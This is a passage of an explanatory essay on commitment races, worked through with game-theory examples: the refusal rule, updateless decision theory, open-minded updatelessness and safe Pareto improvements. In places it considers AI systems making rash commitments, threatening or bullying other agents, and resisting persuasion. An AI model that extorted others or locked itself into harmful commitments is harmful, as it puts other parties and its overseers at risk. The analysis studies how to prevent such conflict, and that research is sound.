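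The children in the novel gradually agree on what is fair, and refusals become rarer. One reader doubted that agents in general could do the same. If you revise your idea of fairness because others keep rejecting it, you may become exploitable again. If you never revise it, and the situation is complicated enough that ideas of fairness differ widely, the losses could be almost as bad as under flat refusal. Mikhail Samin, who has written a guide to using the rule against threats, answered that children can learn from each other in this way, but that a grown-up dealing with aliens probably shouldn't revise at all. In the table, two players whose demands are 4 apart lose nearly half of the sum on average. The rule therefore keeps losses small only if agents start with roughly similar ideas of fairness.

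### Chicken, unknown payoffs and stones

Samin proposes working out a fair outcome and trying to agree on it. If the other side insists on more, you give in with a probability low enough that they expect to do worse than under the fair outcome. He applies this to a version of Chicken in which both drivers lose 100 if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gets 5. The drivers would average 2 each if they tossed a coin to decide who swerves, which he takes to be fair. If Bob has thrown out his steering wheel, Alice should swerve 97 percent of the time. Bob then expects 1.85, less than he would have expected from the coin toss. Alice expects to lose about 4, whereas she would lose 100 if she never gave in.

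Alice can be so accommodating because a crash would hurt Bob badly. When a threat costs little to carry out, the same reasoning requires the target to give in much less often. In the extortion example, where Alice demands $1,000 and pressing her button would cost her $500, Bob has to pay less than one time in three for the threat to lose her money on average. If she has wired up the button anyway, he loses about $7,000 on average, when he could have paid $1,000.

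Bob can work out that probability only if he knows what pressing the button would cost Alice. If he knows only that it would cost her between $100 and $500, he has to assume $100 and pay less than one time in eleven. Samin advises a victim who knows nothing about the other side's payoffs to refuse altogether. This advice matters because a threatener has a motive to mislead. If the button really costs Alice $100 but she convinces Bob that it costs $500, he pays about one time in three, and she gains about $267 on average.

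Samin also considers an opponent whose behaviour doesn't depend on yours, which he compares to a stone with "Threat" written on it. He would respond to it as he would to any other threat. He argues that if you look only at what such an opponent does, and not at what goes on inside it, you will have fewer stones thrown at you. One commenter objected that any driver would swerve to avoid a boulder rolling toward the car, so agents would have an incentive to make themselves look like boulders. Samin answered that he meant a player with fixed behaviour in a game with known payoffs. He thinks an agent should swerve for a boulder that nobody sent, but not for one that somebody made, or turned themselves into, because they expected others to swerve.

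Arbital makes the same distinction. If you meet a robot whose code rejects every offer under $9, and you believe somebody designed it, you should offer it $9 at most 55 percent of the time. Otherwise any agent that can rewrite itself will turn itself into such a robot. But nobody should refuse to harvest a field because it yields an "unfair" amount of grain. This makes Samin's advice harder to follow than it sounds, because a natural boulder and a manufactured one roll the same way. The agent has to find out, or guess, how the boulder came to be in its path.

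The most important case for the race is an opponent who committed first, and Samin thinks the answer is simple. Suppose the proposer has bound herself to offer $4 whatever happens. The responder still accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6. He can ignore when he learned of her commitment, just as he can ignore the colour of the money, and he does not have to bind himself in advance. In Samin's view, an agent that reasons well can do what works when the time comes, without rewriting itself first. Yudkowsky similarly expects that once both sides are sophisticated enough to reason like this, neither will gain by being more sophisticated than the other.

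### What counts as a threat

Someone who ignored every demand backed by an unpleasant consequence would soon be in trouble. One commenter gave the example "pay your mortgage or we'll repossess your house". The bank repossesses houses to get its money back, and would want to even if the prospect of repossession had never persuaded anyone to pay. In Parfit's terms the bank is giving a warning, so the refusal rule doesn't apply. Samin agreed, but made an exception for agents that have been changed, by themselves or by someone else, to want to do the harmful thing. The rule still applies to them, since otherwise a threatener could escape it by learning to enjoy carrying out her threats.

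Punishment for crime is harder to classify. Samin accepts locking up people who would otherwise commit more crimes, but thinks that punishment meant only to deter would not work on smarter agents. A commenter replied that the state has a reason to punish anyway, to set an example for everyone else, so even a very intelligent citizen should take the prospect of punishment seriously.

The refusal rule is a threat by Parfit's definition, as is any plan to turn down low offers. Readers of *Planecrash* noticed this, and one of them guessed that Yudkowsky's sense of "threat" depends on fairness, so that insisting on 9 counts as a threat but insisting on 5 doesn't. Yudkowsky's view needs some such distinction, which is easy to draw when two people with equal claims divide a sum of money but much harder in games where the players differ in what they want or contribute.

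### How far Kokotajlo agrees

Kokotajlo, using the word in his own narrow sense, calls Yudkowsky's reasoning nonconsequentialist. An agent that follows the refusal rule will turn down a guaranteed $4 because of where the offer came from, even when refusing can no longer lead to a better offer.

Kokotajlo replied that he thought he agreed with all of this reasoning, and that agents worthy of being called rational would probably handle these cases gracefully and safely. He worries about whether the AI systems people build will be like that. Experts asked for an account of rationality today, he wrote, will offer causal or evidential decision theory, or the advice to choose a best response, all of which are consequentialist in his sense. Developers might deliberately build one of these into a system. A system might also pick up consequentialist habits early in its development, or keep them because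 they work well when no other agents are around and in many situations when they are. By the time it could turn itself into something better, it might already be thinking about commitment races and caught up in one.

In a later comment he gave some reasons for hope. Once an agent understands commitment races, it has a motive to stop being a narrow consequentialist. Realistic agents, he thinks, don't start out as narrow consequentialists unless somebody designs them that way, and they may have evolved or learned defences against exploitation. The more agents have such defences, the less there is to gain from bullying. He didn't think these considerations had solved the problem, and he still counted it among his top priorities.

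Yudkowsky and Kokotajlo largely agree about the Ultimatum Game, and they also agree that agents who reliably give in can end up racing. Yudkowsky's claim is about agents that are already rational, while Kokotajlo is mainly worried about what agents might bind themselves to before they become rational. Even if Yudkowsky is entirely right, that earlier period is still dangerous, and its length depends on how people build AI systems.

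### The analogy with the Prisoner's Dilemma

Yudkowsky's confidence also stems from his doubts about textbook game theory, which holds that two rational players who meet once in a Prisoner's Dilemma must betray each other. He found it hard to believe that two perfectly sane and extremely intelligent beings who knew all about each other could do no better, so he looked for an alternative and developed timeless decision theory, a forerunner of the logical decision theories. He recommends the same suspicion toward any argument that whoever moves first in logical time gets $9 and leaves the other $1, especially if it implies that the agent with less computing power should win.

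The search led to a formal result for the Prisoner's Dilemma. The simplest cooperating program, described earlier, cooperates only with exact copies of itself, so a trivial difference in the code makes it betray the other program. *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014) used a theorem of mathematical logic to construct programs that can cooperate without being copies. Each looks for a proof that the other will cooperate with it. Yudkowsky, a co-author, could fairly say that rational agents had once seemed doomed to a bad outcome and that the theory had been at fault.

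Anthony DiGiovanni, who researches conflict between AI systems, doesn't think this carries over to commitment races. Even in the Prisoner's Dilemma, players whose programs can read each other still face an equilibrium selection problem. With the payoffs from Yudkowsky's 2013 example, Bob might use his program to demand a weighted coin flip in which both cooperate 70 percent of the time, and Alice cooperates while Bob betrays her the rest of the time. Alice would then expect 2.1 and Bob 3.6. If the alternative is mutual betrayal, which gives her 2, her best response is to accept. Equal cooperation stands out because the game is symmetric, but in asymmetric games several outcomes can look fair. DiGiovanni also points out that Yudkowsky's argument assumes the agents already know all about each other, whereas in a commitment race they have to choose their programs before they have that knowledge.

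DiGiovanni suspects that the real disagreement is about whether highly intelligent agents will all arrive at the same way of making decisions, and expect this of each other. If they do, they can coordinate without bargaining over whose idea of fairness to use. He thinks there is a substantial chance that they won't, and notes that well-informed people still disagree about what it means to do well in the standard puzzles of decision theory. Human disagreement is weak evidence about much more capable minds, but it gives no reason to expect them to converge. The programs in the 2014 paper had one obvious outcome to aim for, whereas people dividing $10 to the cent can aim for any of about a thousand.

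In an Arbital example, the ability to refuse leads to a very unfair result. A logical decision theorist faces a proposer who chooses her best response to whatever she predicts he will do. He does best to reject any offer under $9, so she gives him $9. The theory that justifies turning down $1 therefore also justifies taking nearly everything from someone who will give in. According to the same article, two logical decision theorists who meet seem at first to face "precommitment warfare" with no obvious advantage for either side. The refusal rule resolves this by adding an idea of fairness, which nobody had derived from the decision theory itself.

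Yudkowsky wrote that he expected the correct version of his reasoning to generalise to all cases, but he had worked it out for a game with one sum to divide and a fair share that most people would recognise, and he gave no proof for other cases. He later agreed that there is a basic structural problem he doesn't know how to resolve, and said that he had been describing properties a solution would need. Wei Dai, who originated updateless decision theory, is less sure than Yudkowsky that a good solution exists even in theory.

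## The view that there may be no general solution

Dai had been thinking about commitment races on and off since 2009, before they had that name. In a comment on Kokotajlo's post, he wrote that he hadn't made much progress and that everyone else working on the problem seemed to be stuck in roughly the same place. He understood what Yudkowsky would do in the Ultimatum Game, but he didn't know how to turn that reasoning into a decision theory, even an informal one. He worried that readers would think people already know roughly what agents should do in a commitment race and only have to get AI systems to do it.

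He also found it plausible that rational agents do race. Each would use every trick it could to make good commitments quickly while limiting the risks, or the agents would race and trade in some messy mixture. Cleverer agents would then simply be better at racing.

Yudkowsky has no theory either. He could use the properties he described to rule out some proposals as naive, but he could not derive a solution from first principles. He is hopeful because of the Prisoner's Dilemma, while Dai is doubtful because he has seen one attempt after another get stuck. Failed attempts are weak evidence that a problem is insoluble, and how much they support Dai's doubt depends on why they failed.

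### What a general solution would have to do

A general solution would be a way of choosing that works in any game, including games with no obvious fair outcome. An agent using it would not lose out to agents that make threats. Two agents using it would not destroy much of what they were bargaining over, even if their beliefs or ideas of fairness differed somewhat, and neither would gain by committing earlier. An agent with limited time to think would also have to be able to work out what to do.

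An agent can easily meet some of these requirements by giving up others. A narrow consequentialist has an answer in every game, but anyone who commits first can exploit it. Always refusing unfair offers is hard to exploit but wasteful. The refusal rule wastes less, but someone has to specify a fair share for every new game.

### Updateless decision theory

Updateless decision theory (UDT) seems to meet several of these requirements. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* defines the best agent as the one with the best mapping from observations to actions, across a probability distribution over all possible histories of the world. That distribution is the agent's prior, its beliefs before it made any observations.

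Martín Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, explains updatelessness with a thought experiment called counterfactual mugging. Someone who can predict your choices tosses a fair coin. On heads, he asks you for $100. On tails, he gives you $1,000, but only if he predicts that you would have paid on heads. Once the coin has landed heads, paying gains you nothing, so an agent that reasons causally or evidentially keeps its $100. Before the toss, either kind of agent would have wanted to commit to paying, because that policy is worth $450 on average and refusing is worth nothing. An updateless agent pays without having made any commitment, because it still judges its policy by the beliefs it had before the toss.

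In UDT1, the first of Dai's versions of the theory, the agent receives an input and works out what would follow if its algorithm returned each possible output for that input. It then picks the output with the best results. McAllister (2011) formalizes this in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, using a sequence of programs, a set of possible inputs and a set of possible outputs.

UDT1 has trouble when copies of an agent receive different inputs. In Dai's example, someone learns that she has just been copied and that the copies are numbered 1 and 2. Each copy must choose A or B without talking to the other. If they choose differently, each gets $10. Otherwise they get nothing. Copy 1 can't tell whether A or B is better, because that depends on what copy 2 does with a different input.

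UDT1.1 solves this by choosing the whole mapping from inputs to outputs at once. Of the four possible mappings, "A if 1, B if 2" and its reverse win. Both copies run the same calculation, so they choose the same mapping as long as they break the tie in the same way. Each copy then gives the output that the mapping assigns to its number.

The same method deals with a simple kind of threat. Suppose Alice and Bob are dividing 10, and Bob can predict her. He will demand 8 if she would give in, and otherwise he will settle for an even split. A mapping in which she gives in to the demand is worth 2 to her and one in which she refuses is worth 5, so UDT1.1 picks one in which she refuses. Alice doesn't have to bind herself before Bob does, or even think of the problem before he makes his demand. If every agent could do this, none would have a reason to hurry to commit.

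One commenter on Kokotajlo's post described UDT as the power to travel back in logical time. An agent that faces blackmail can ask what it would have committed to if it had thought of the situation beforehand, with its present intelligence, and then do that. Kokotajlo asked what "present intelligence" includes. If it includes the knowledge that people will threaten the agent anyway, the agent will commit to giving in and will be bullied. If it leaves out too much of what the agent has learned, the agent will commit to things that are obviously foolish in hindsight. He recalled several ways to draw the line, each of which failed differently.

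### Choosing how long to think

An agent using UDT1.1 chooses well if it knows what would follow from each mapping. A real agent needs time to work this out, partly by predicting what other agents will do. Dai noticed that thinking longer can hurt an agent. In his example, two UDT1 agents play a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Agent A has 10^100 steps of computation, and agent B has vastly more. While B is working out the consequences of its options, it is likely to simulate A from start to finish. B then treats A's choice as fixed and defects. If A can foresee this, it has no reason to cooperate, so B's extra computation hurts both agents.

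Dai's proposed remedy was UDT2, which he described in a 2011 email and later reposted in *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*. It changes UDT1 so that the agent chooses a program to turn itself into, instead of choosing an output, and treats the time it spends deciding as one of the consequences of its decision.

To do this, the agent runs a component that keeps improving its guesses about mathematical questions. At regular intervals, the agent pauses the component and uses its current guesses to estimate how good the results would be if the agent turned itself into each of various programs. One option is always to let the component run for another period and then estimate again. The agent takes the option with the highest expected value.

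In the Prisoner's Dilemma example, Dai hoped that A would turn itself into a program he called K. K simulates the original A and B, and cooperates only if both of them turn themselves into K within some time limit. If B finds out that A has become K, B can easily prove that A will betray unless B becomes K too, so learning about A no longer tempts B to betray. Dai thought it plausible that agents would choose to become K, but he didn't prove it. When he reposted the email, he wrote that he wasn't very happy with UDT2.

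UDT2 is more realistic than UDT1.1 because it accounts for the time that thinking takes, but this brings the race back. At every interruption, Alice has to decide whether to bind herself now or think for longer. If she thinks for longer, she might find a better program, but she might also learn that Bob has already become an agent she will give in to. If Bob expected her to find out, he had every reason to become one. Kokotajlo credits Dai with discovering this trade-off. Dai wrote that UDT2 is more or less compatible with the possibility that everyone tries to win the race by being clever, though it may be far from the cleverest approach. In 2023 he titled a post *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*.

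A commenter on Soto's post doubted that updateless agents could race at all, because each agent's algorithm determines its decision before it starts calculating. The calculation only reveals that decision, so neither agent decides first. Soto agreed that there is a mathematical fact about what each will do, but replied that the agents don't know it yet. Suppose Alice suspects that Bob is running a rough simulation of her and will swerve if it shows her going straight. She then has a reason to settle on going straight before she learns anything about Bob that might change her mind. If she does, she comes first in logical time, even if Bob acts before her in clock time, but she has given less thought to her policy.

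### Commitments with conditions

An agent could perhaps commit early and still think later, if its commitment took account of what it would learn in the meantime. One commenter on *The Commitment Races problem* suggested a promise that when the agent meets someone to bargain with, the two will use some procedure to agree on a description of the world, and then apply a standard formula for dividing the gains. The agent can go on improving its beliefs until the meeting. It still has to decide in advance which formulas it would accept, and other agents may have decided differently, so the problem of equilibrium selection remains. The commenter hoped that the promise would at least separate this problem from that of committing before thinking.

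Kokotajlo thought the commitment might be reasonable but wanted stronger grounds for calling it safe, because other commitments had looked good to him and turned out to be dangerous. When a commenter suggested that an agent could always add an exception for whatever it had not yet learned, he answered more generally that working out the right exceptions takes a long time. In the meantime, the agent may realise that a certain kind of opponent will threaten it whatever it does, and a coward will then add an exception for that opponent. Such conditions help an agent that already knows what it wants to be flexible about, but an agent in a hurry lacks that knowledge.

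### When opponents think alike

Dai came across a 2009 remark about how much computing power to use. An agent that follows timeless decision theory can't always gain by thinking less, because its choice to think less might be correlated with its opponents' choices to do so. Dai thought this could be a way out of the race to think as little as possible.

The 8-or-wait game, in which each player either commits to taking 8 out of 10 or waits, shows how much correlation it would take. Suppose Alice thinks there is a probability *c* that Bob reasons so much like her that he will do whatever she does, and that otherwise he commits with probability *p* regardless of her choice. If she takes the correlation into account, committing is worth (1 − *c*) × 8(1 − *p*) to her, and waiting is worth 5*c* + (1 − *c*)(5 − 3*p*).

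| If Bob reasons independently, he commits with probability | Alice should wait if *c* is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.375 |
| 0.2 | 0.286 |
| 0.5 | 0.091 |
| 0.6 or more | 0 |

If *p* is 0.5, a 10 percent chance that Bob thinks as Alice does is enough to stop her from racing. Committing is most tempting when she is sure that an independent Bob would wait, and even then a 40 percent chance is enough. So agents of the same design may well avoid the race.

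The argument is weaker for agents built by different people for different purposes. Alice would have to estimate how similar Bob's reasoning is to hers, and she can only do that by thinking about Bob, which is what she was trying to avoid. Dai recognised a version of this difficulty. He wrote that using this sort of reasoning to decide how long to let an AI system think before it makes commitments would be "a really hairy thing to have to do". He would prefer to build systems that can work out such questions for themselves.

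### Learning and strategic advantage

Soto argues that the trouble with UDT comes from a basic trade-off, not from the details of any version. He thinks he and the researcher Abram Demski found this trade-off in their work on the theory. The more an agent lets its actions depend on what it learns, the better it can respond to its circumstances, but other agents can use that dependence to manipulate it.

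Counterfactual mugging shows this if you replace the coin with an arithmetic question, such as whether the trillionth digit of pi is even. Before you know the answer, you want to be someone who would pay the $100, but if you learn it and act on it, you lose the benefit of that policy. Yet knowing mathematics is useful for other purposes, many of which you can't foresee. An agent faces the same trade-off with every fact it might learn, including facts about its opponents.

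Yudkowsky objected that this misdescribes UDT. He wrote that an updateless agent has no reason to fear information, because it responds to whatever it learns as its past self would have wanted. Learning can therefore harm it only if another agent harms itself to punish it for knowing things. Soto agreed that such an agent can learn everything, and had called it "scared" only to make the idea vivid. But he argued that its past self still had to decide which facts its actions should depend on, using a prior that can be badly wrong.

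The 8-or-wait game shows how a wrong prior can hurt an agent. Suppose Alice's prior puts *p*, the probability that Bob commits, at 0.2. She commits because she expects 6.4 from committing and 4.4 from waiting. If *p* is really 0.9, she gets only 0.8 on average, and would have got 2.3 by waiting. If Bob has the same prior about her, he commits too, and both get nothing, even though each followed UDT correctly given that prior.

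Alice would have done better to look at Bob's choice first, as long as he didn't know she was looking. Her expected payoff would then be 8 − 6*p*, compared with 2 if he knew.

| Alice's prior for *p* | Her best choice without looking | If she looks and Bob doesn't know | If she looks and Bob knows | She should look if the chance that he knows is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Commit, for 6.4 | 6.8 | 2 | 1 in 12 |
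| 0.9 | Wait, for 2.3 | 2.6 | 2 | 1 in 2 |

If she thinks there is a one in four chance that Bob will know, she should look in the second case but not in the first. This illustrates Soto's central claim that an agent's existing beliefs determine whether it is worth letting an action depend on a piece of information. No rule can settle this for every prior. Agents with different priors will adopt different policies, and those policies may clash.

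Soto argues that an agent can't solve the problem by learning everything first and deciding afterwards what to use, because the same problem arises for that decision. If the decision depends on everything the agent has learned, an opponent can exploit that dependence, and otherwise the agent has still fixed its policy in advance.

One commenter proposed a compromise: an agent should update on the results of its own calculations but not on its observations. Such an agent would pay in the original counterfactual mugging and would never have a reason to avoid thinking. It would lose money in the version with the digit of pi, but the commenter didn't expect that situation to arise often. Soto doubted the proposal partly because philosophers have long disputed whether a sharp line separates facts of logic from facts of observation. Soto's greater worry was that other agents might not accept the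 same restriction, and those agents can exploit one that always updates on what it works out about them. The commenter was willing to accept some loss for a theory that avoided what he called a mess.

### Whether greater intelligence would help

Soto doesn't think we can assume, as people often do, that very intelligent agents will find a way to cooperate even if nobody today can say how. Some tasks, such as beating a human at Go, have a fixed difficulty, so a sufficiently clever agent can do them. Beating a copy of yourself at Go doesn't get easier as you improve, because the copy improves too. He thinks bargaining without waste is more like playing the copy. Smarter agents will find better ways to cooperate, but also better ways to cheat. Cooperation may improve faster, but that needs a separate argument.

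It is also unclear whether competition would favour updateless agents. Soto points out that an agent that commits to being aggressive because of its prior is making a risky bet, which turns out very well if the others are timid and very badly if they aren't. Gamblers who always maximise their expected wealth tend to go broke sooner than those who keep some money in reserve, so agents that keep learning might outlast agents that don't. But agents that keep learning might also lose most of their resources to exploitation.

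Soto thinks it is less than 50 percent likely that most superintelligent systems will settle on the same high degree of updatelessness and be able to cooperate easily from the start, without falling into commitment races. This is a personal estimate about systems that don't exist yet, and he allows that the problem could be minor in practice. Before they commit to anything rash, agents might notice that most kinds of thinking about each other are safe. He also suggests that people could teach an AI system, early in its development, a few things they are already fairly sure are safe for it to know.

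### A design in which no information does harm

The commenter StrivingForLegibility argued that good design can remove the race. If an agent finds that it would rather not know some fact about its opponent, it has discovered a flaw in how it would handle that fact, and it can fix the flaw. At worst, it can act as it would have without the information. For example, Alice doesn't have to swerve in Chicken just because she hears that Bob has committed to going straight.

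In this design, each agent's program first tries to agree with the other on a joint plan that is good for both. If their ideas of a good plan are incompatible, Alice's program limits Bob's expected payoff to slightly less than he would have got under the plan she considers best, and does as well as it can for her within that limit. Bob's program does the same to Alice, using the plan he considers best. Under this fallback, which closely resembles the refusal rule, Bob does best by letting Alice see that he will cooperate, so he should be glad for her to think about him as much as she likes.

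Soto shared many of these intuitions but didn't think they amounted to a general solution. In his view, an agent that information can never harm must also be one that could never gain from making a commitment, and only a completely updateless agent fits that description. Such an agent stakes everything on its prior. He also asked why Alice should expect her idea of fairness to influence Bob's behaviour, when Bob might instead punish her for holding it.

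The commenter then reframed the disagreement, saying that it is easier to design one system with sensible beliefs than to find a method that works whatever beliefs a system starts with. Soto agreed that no method could work for all starting beliefs, because an agent with a perverse enough prior draws worse conclusions the more it observes. But he was asking about the priors that AI systems might actually have, and he saw no convincing reason to expect those to be good enough.

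This narrows Dai's question considerably. No solution is general in the sense of working for every prior, but the same is true of ordinary learning, and people still manage to learn. Soto's argument doesn't rule out a solution that works for the priors real agents are likely to have, which is what would matter in practice. It does imply that such a solution would have to explain where agents' beliefs about each other come from, which neither UDT nor the refusal rule does.

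### Open-minded updatelessness

An early prior can also leave out a possibility. In *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), Macé, Clifton and Kollin consider agents that fix their policy before they have thought of some important possibility. They call an agent closed-minded if it sticks to its old policy when a new possibility occurs to it. An open-minded agent asks what probability it should have given that possibility at the start, and follows the policy it should have adopted then. It still doesn't update on ordinary evidence.

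Their main example is a game of Chicken in which the other driver moves first and can predict Alice perfectly. Alice gets 0 if she goes straight and he swerves, −1 if only she swerves, and −10 if they crash. If her policy is to always go straight, a normal driver foresees this and swerves, but a "crazy" one goes straight regardless. If the probability that he is crazy is *c*, this policy is worth −10*c* to her. A policy of swerving whenever he goes straight is worth −1. She should therefore always go straight if *c* is below one tenth, and otherwise swerve if he goes straight.

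Now suppose it has never occurred to Alice that the driver could be crazy. She plans to go straight and expects him to swerve. She thinks of crazy drivers only when she sees him coming straight at her. If she is closed-minded, she carries on and crashes. If she is open-minded and decides she should have considered both kinds of driver equally likely, going straight is worth −5 by her revised prior, so she swerves.

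A normal driver can exploit this by going straight, because he knows that Alice will then think of crazy drivers and swerve. She gets −1, whereas she would have got 0 by staying closed-minded. Macé and colleagues define another version, in which the agent keeps its policy if revising it would expose the agent to this trick, but that agent crashes if the driver really is crazy. They show that in some games no policy is both best by the agent's revised prior and safe from exploitation. They prefer the policy that is best by the revised prior, and accept that others will sometimes exploit it.

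The trick fails if Alice decides that she should have given crazy drivers a probability of only 5 percent, because always going straight is then worth −0.5, still better than −1. So an open-minded agent is vulnerable mainly to possibilities that it comes to regard as fairly likely, but a clever opponent would choose those.

Kokotajlo made this objection in general terms, arguing that agents can influence what others become aware of, so someone can threaten an open-minded agent and expect the threat itself to make the agent give in. He added that he wrote his original post after realising, in conversation with Demski, that going updateless didn't solve the problem.

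Soto sees open-mindedness as a way to find out which partial commitments look safe given current knowledge of game theory, and doesn't think it removes the trade-off. One commenter partly disagreed, arguing that if an agent can think of a specific way in which staying open-minded would hurt it, it can decide to stop, and if it can't, it would be arbitrary to assume that harm is likely. This is a fair defence of open-mindedness as a standard for individual agents, but the standard doesn't stop them from racing. Macé and colleagues acknowledge that an open-minded agent might want to become closed-minded if others find closed-minded policies easier to simulate, since this would make its commitments more effective. It would then have the familiar motive to do so early.

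Demski has continued to develop the idea in his essays *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) and *Geometric UDT* (2025). LessWrong's entry *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, which he last edited in May 2026, lists both essays. It describes the aim as combining the advantages of updating and not updating, by allowing some changes to an agent's probabilities but not a full update on evidence.

### Kokotajlo's weaker claim

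Another commenter on Soto's post concluded that people want something from decision theory that it can provide only in very simple situations, roughly those with a single player. He wrote that it would be better to accept that problems with several players won't reduce to single-player problems. Soto agreed that there is a fundamental obstacle, at least in how people now model these interactions, but added that many practical measures could still help.

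Kokotajlo defended a more limited version of this view in his reply to Dai. He suggested that no simple algorithm like causal decision theory, evidential decision theory or the versions of UDT may do well in a realistic setting. In such a setting, many different agents interact over a long period, learn about each other, and can modify themselves. He thought the best tenth of humans, or even most humans, might do better than the best such algorithm, though he hoped he was wrong. If he is right, then just as people can have good judgement without being able to write it down, capable agents can handle commitment races reasonably well even though the search for a formula may fail.

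He therefore suggested considering other kinds of decision procedure. One is to imagine a person you regard as wise, virtuous and good at philosophy, remove their remaining faults, and put them in a safe simulated environment with any tools they want and perhaps the ability to copy themselves. Doing whatever this person would decide is also an algorithm, at least in principle. It would arguably do better than any of the familiar theories, because the person could work out what they recommend and ignore them when they seemed foolish. But it assumes that the builders can recognise wisdom about commitment races, and that the person's judgement would still be sound in situations unlike any that humans have faced. It would also take far too much computation to run as described, so it is more useful as a standard of comparison than as a design.

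Kokotajlo's other main suggestion keeps an ordinary decision theory and adds a constraint against being exploited. A classifier scores each action the agent considers on whether taking it would amount to letting someone exploit the agent, and the agent avoids actions that score too high. A variant treats being exploited as an extremely bad outcome, which the agent weighs like any other outcome.

The defence then depends on the classifier, and an opponent might look for a form of exploitation that it doesn't recognise. Kokotajlo thought this might not be a hard problem. An agent facing someone far more intelligent is probably in trouble anyway, and the classifier could count any deal as exploitation if the opponent found it by searching a simulation of the agent. The agent would then be vulnerable only if it didn't know about the simulation. A more advanced agent could also revise its classifier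 through moral and philosophical reasoning, as long as it applied the classifier to that reasoning too, so that nobody could talk it into weakening its defences.

The constraint could also do more harm than good. If the classifier flags too many offers as exploitation, the agent will turn down good deals, and even a perfect classifier doesn't prevent harm. Kokotajlo pointed out that you can smash a rock even though you can't exploit it. If enough opponents have already committed to hurting anyone who doesn't surrender, an agent that can't be exploited might suffer more than one that can. The constraint also needs a definition of exploitation that separates unfair demands from fair ones. Dai couldn't see how to derive that judgement from a decision theory, and Kokotajlo's proposal leaves it to something learned, evolved or copied from people.

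History may offer some guidance. Kokotajlo noted that in many cultures people could choose to swear oaths, and would lose a great deal of status if they broke them. Different societies have also developed ideas of fairness that let people with conflicting interests cooperate without rewarding bullies, and the historical record gives some indication of which ideas worked, even between people from different cultures. Dai was less hopeful about relying on human judgement. He also pointed out that if decision theory has no simple and elegant solution, a simple and elegant account of how to solve philosophical problems is less likely to exist, so handing the question to a system that is good at philosophy might not be easy either.

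Kokotajlo also proposed a way for an agent to gain time. Before it knows much about other agents, it could make a cautious change to itself so that it keeps thinking but puts off thinking about what potential enemies might do. It could then study commitment races and cooperation in general, and adopt a bargaining strategy before considering any particular agent. Soto's trade-off still applies, since the agent must judge which thoughts are safe before it has them, but making that judgment may be much easier than choosing the right commitment at once. Kokotajlo thought things might mostly work out if the agents are clever enough to do this before they stumble on too much information about each other.

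## The view that the harm can be limited without settling who gets what

The refusal rule and updateless decision theory are both attempts to work out which demands an agent should accept. Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a London organisation that tries to prevent conflict between powerful AI systems, have mostly worked on the easier problem of making failed bargaining less destructive, without settling how agents will bargain.

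Suppose two countries would go to war over a territory worth 10 to each. The stronger country has a 60 percent chance of winning, and the war would cost each side 3, so the stronger would get 3 on average and the weaker 1. If they hold a lottery with the same odds instead, they get 6 and 4 on average. Neither has to lower its demands or agree about who deserves the land. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes a similar device, in which agents bargain as they otherwise would but honour the result of a simulated war if they fail to agree. It cites single combat as a historical precedent, along with "counting coup", in which warriors of the North American plains won honour by touching an enemy instead of killing him.

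According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the first version of the idea in unpublished work at the Center in 2016. Tobias Baumann wrote the first public account in 2017, and Yudkowsky independently considered a similar idea.

### Safe Pareto improvements

A Pareto improvement is a change that leaves nobody worse off and at least one person better off. Whether a deal is a Pareto improvement usually depends on what would have happened without it. In Chicken, a coin toss to decide who swerves is an improvement for two drivers who expect to crash, but not for a driver who expects the other to swerve. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, looked for changes that would be improvements no matter how the players would otherwise have played.

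In their main example, two countries called Aliceland and Bobbesia both want a desert that contains oil. Each can demand it or refrain, and each can raise an army or not. A country that disarms alone gets invaded, so both will arm, and the game comes down to this:

| | Bobbesia demands | Bobbesia refrains |
|---|---|---|
| **Aliceland demands** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| **Aliceland refrains** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

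If neither country had an army, two rival demands would not lead to war, and each country would get 1 instead of −3. The other payoffs would stay the same.

Each parliament leaves the decision to a commission that it trusts, without knowing what the commission will do. The parliaments could forbid both commissions to raise an army and make them treat a clash of unarmed demands as if it were as bad as war, perhaps by cutting the commissioners' pay when one occurs. The commissions then face the same choices with the same rewards as before, so they should make the same demands, and a clash that would have led to war now leads to a harmless quarrel.

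With these payoffs, in the equilibrium where both sides use the same strategy, each demands the desert a quarter of the time. They go to war one time in sixteen, and each expects a payoff of 0.75. Under the new instructions, each expects 1. But the parliaments don't need these figures to justify the new instructions, because the instructions are at least as good for both of them in every case.

A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) is therefore a change to how agents bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were. Oesterheld and Conitzer derive their SPIs from two assumptions about the representatives. The first is that representatives never choose an option if some alternative is better whatever the other side does, and that removing such options doesn't affect their behaviour. The second is that they play two games in the same way if the games differ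 only in the names of the options and the scale of the payoffs. Schelling's work gives a reason to doubt the second assumption, since people often use names and context to coordinate. The first assumption usually requires that the representatives cannot make commitments of their own. The proof would not apply if the two commissions could make binding commitments, so somebody has to put the SPI in place before handing the bargaining over to agents that might race.

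Each parliament can write its instructions as a conditional program that follows the new rules if the other side's instructions match, and otherwise demands the desert with an army. If both do this, neither gains by breaking the arrangement. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that such programs can form an equilibrium for any SPI, as long as the original game would have given each player at least the lowest payoff the others could force on it.

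Some SPIs need only one player to change its instructions. In another of their examples, two robots share a resource. The first robot steals from it, so the second guards it closely, which slows both down. They also disagree about which of two projects to work on. The first robot's owner can bind it not to steal, and adjust its goals so that the choice of project looks the same as before. The second robot then has no reason to guard the resource. Whatever the robots would have done about the projects, the second owner gains 1 and the first gains 1 or 2.

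If only one owner can make commitments, she might prefer to bind her robot to her favourite project and leave the other owner to adapt. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that the other owner may already resist such tricks, out of a sense of fairness or to protect his reputation, even if he cannot make the detailed commitments that an SPI requires.

### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal is an SPI against threats. In the earlier extortion example, Alice demands $1,000 and can press a button that costs her $500 and destroys Bob's $10,000. Suppose Bob pays 80 percent of the time. On average, Alice gains $700 and Bob loses $2,800, and $2,000 of his loss comes from the times he refuses.

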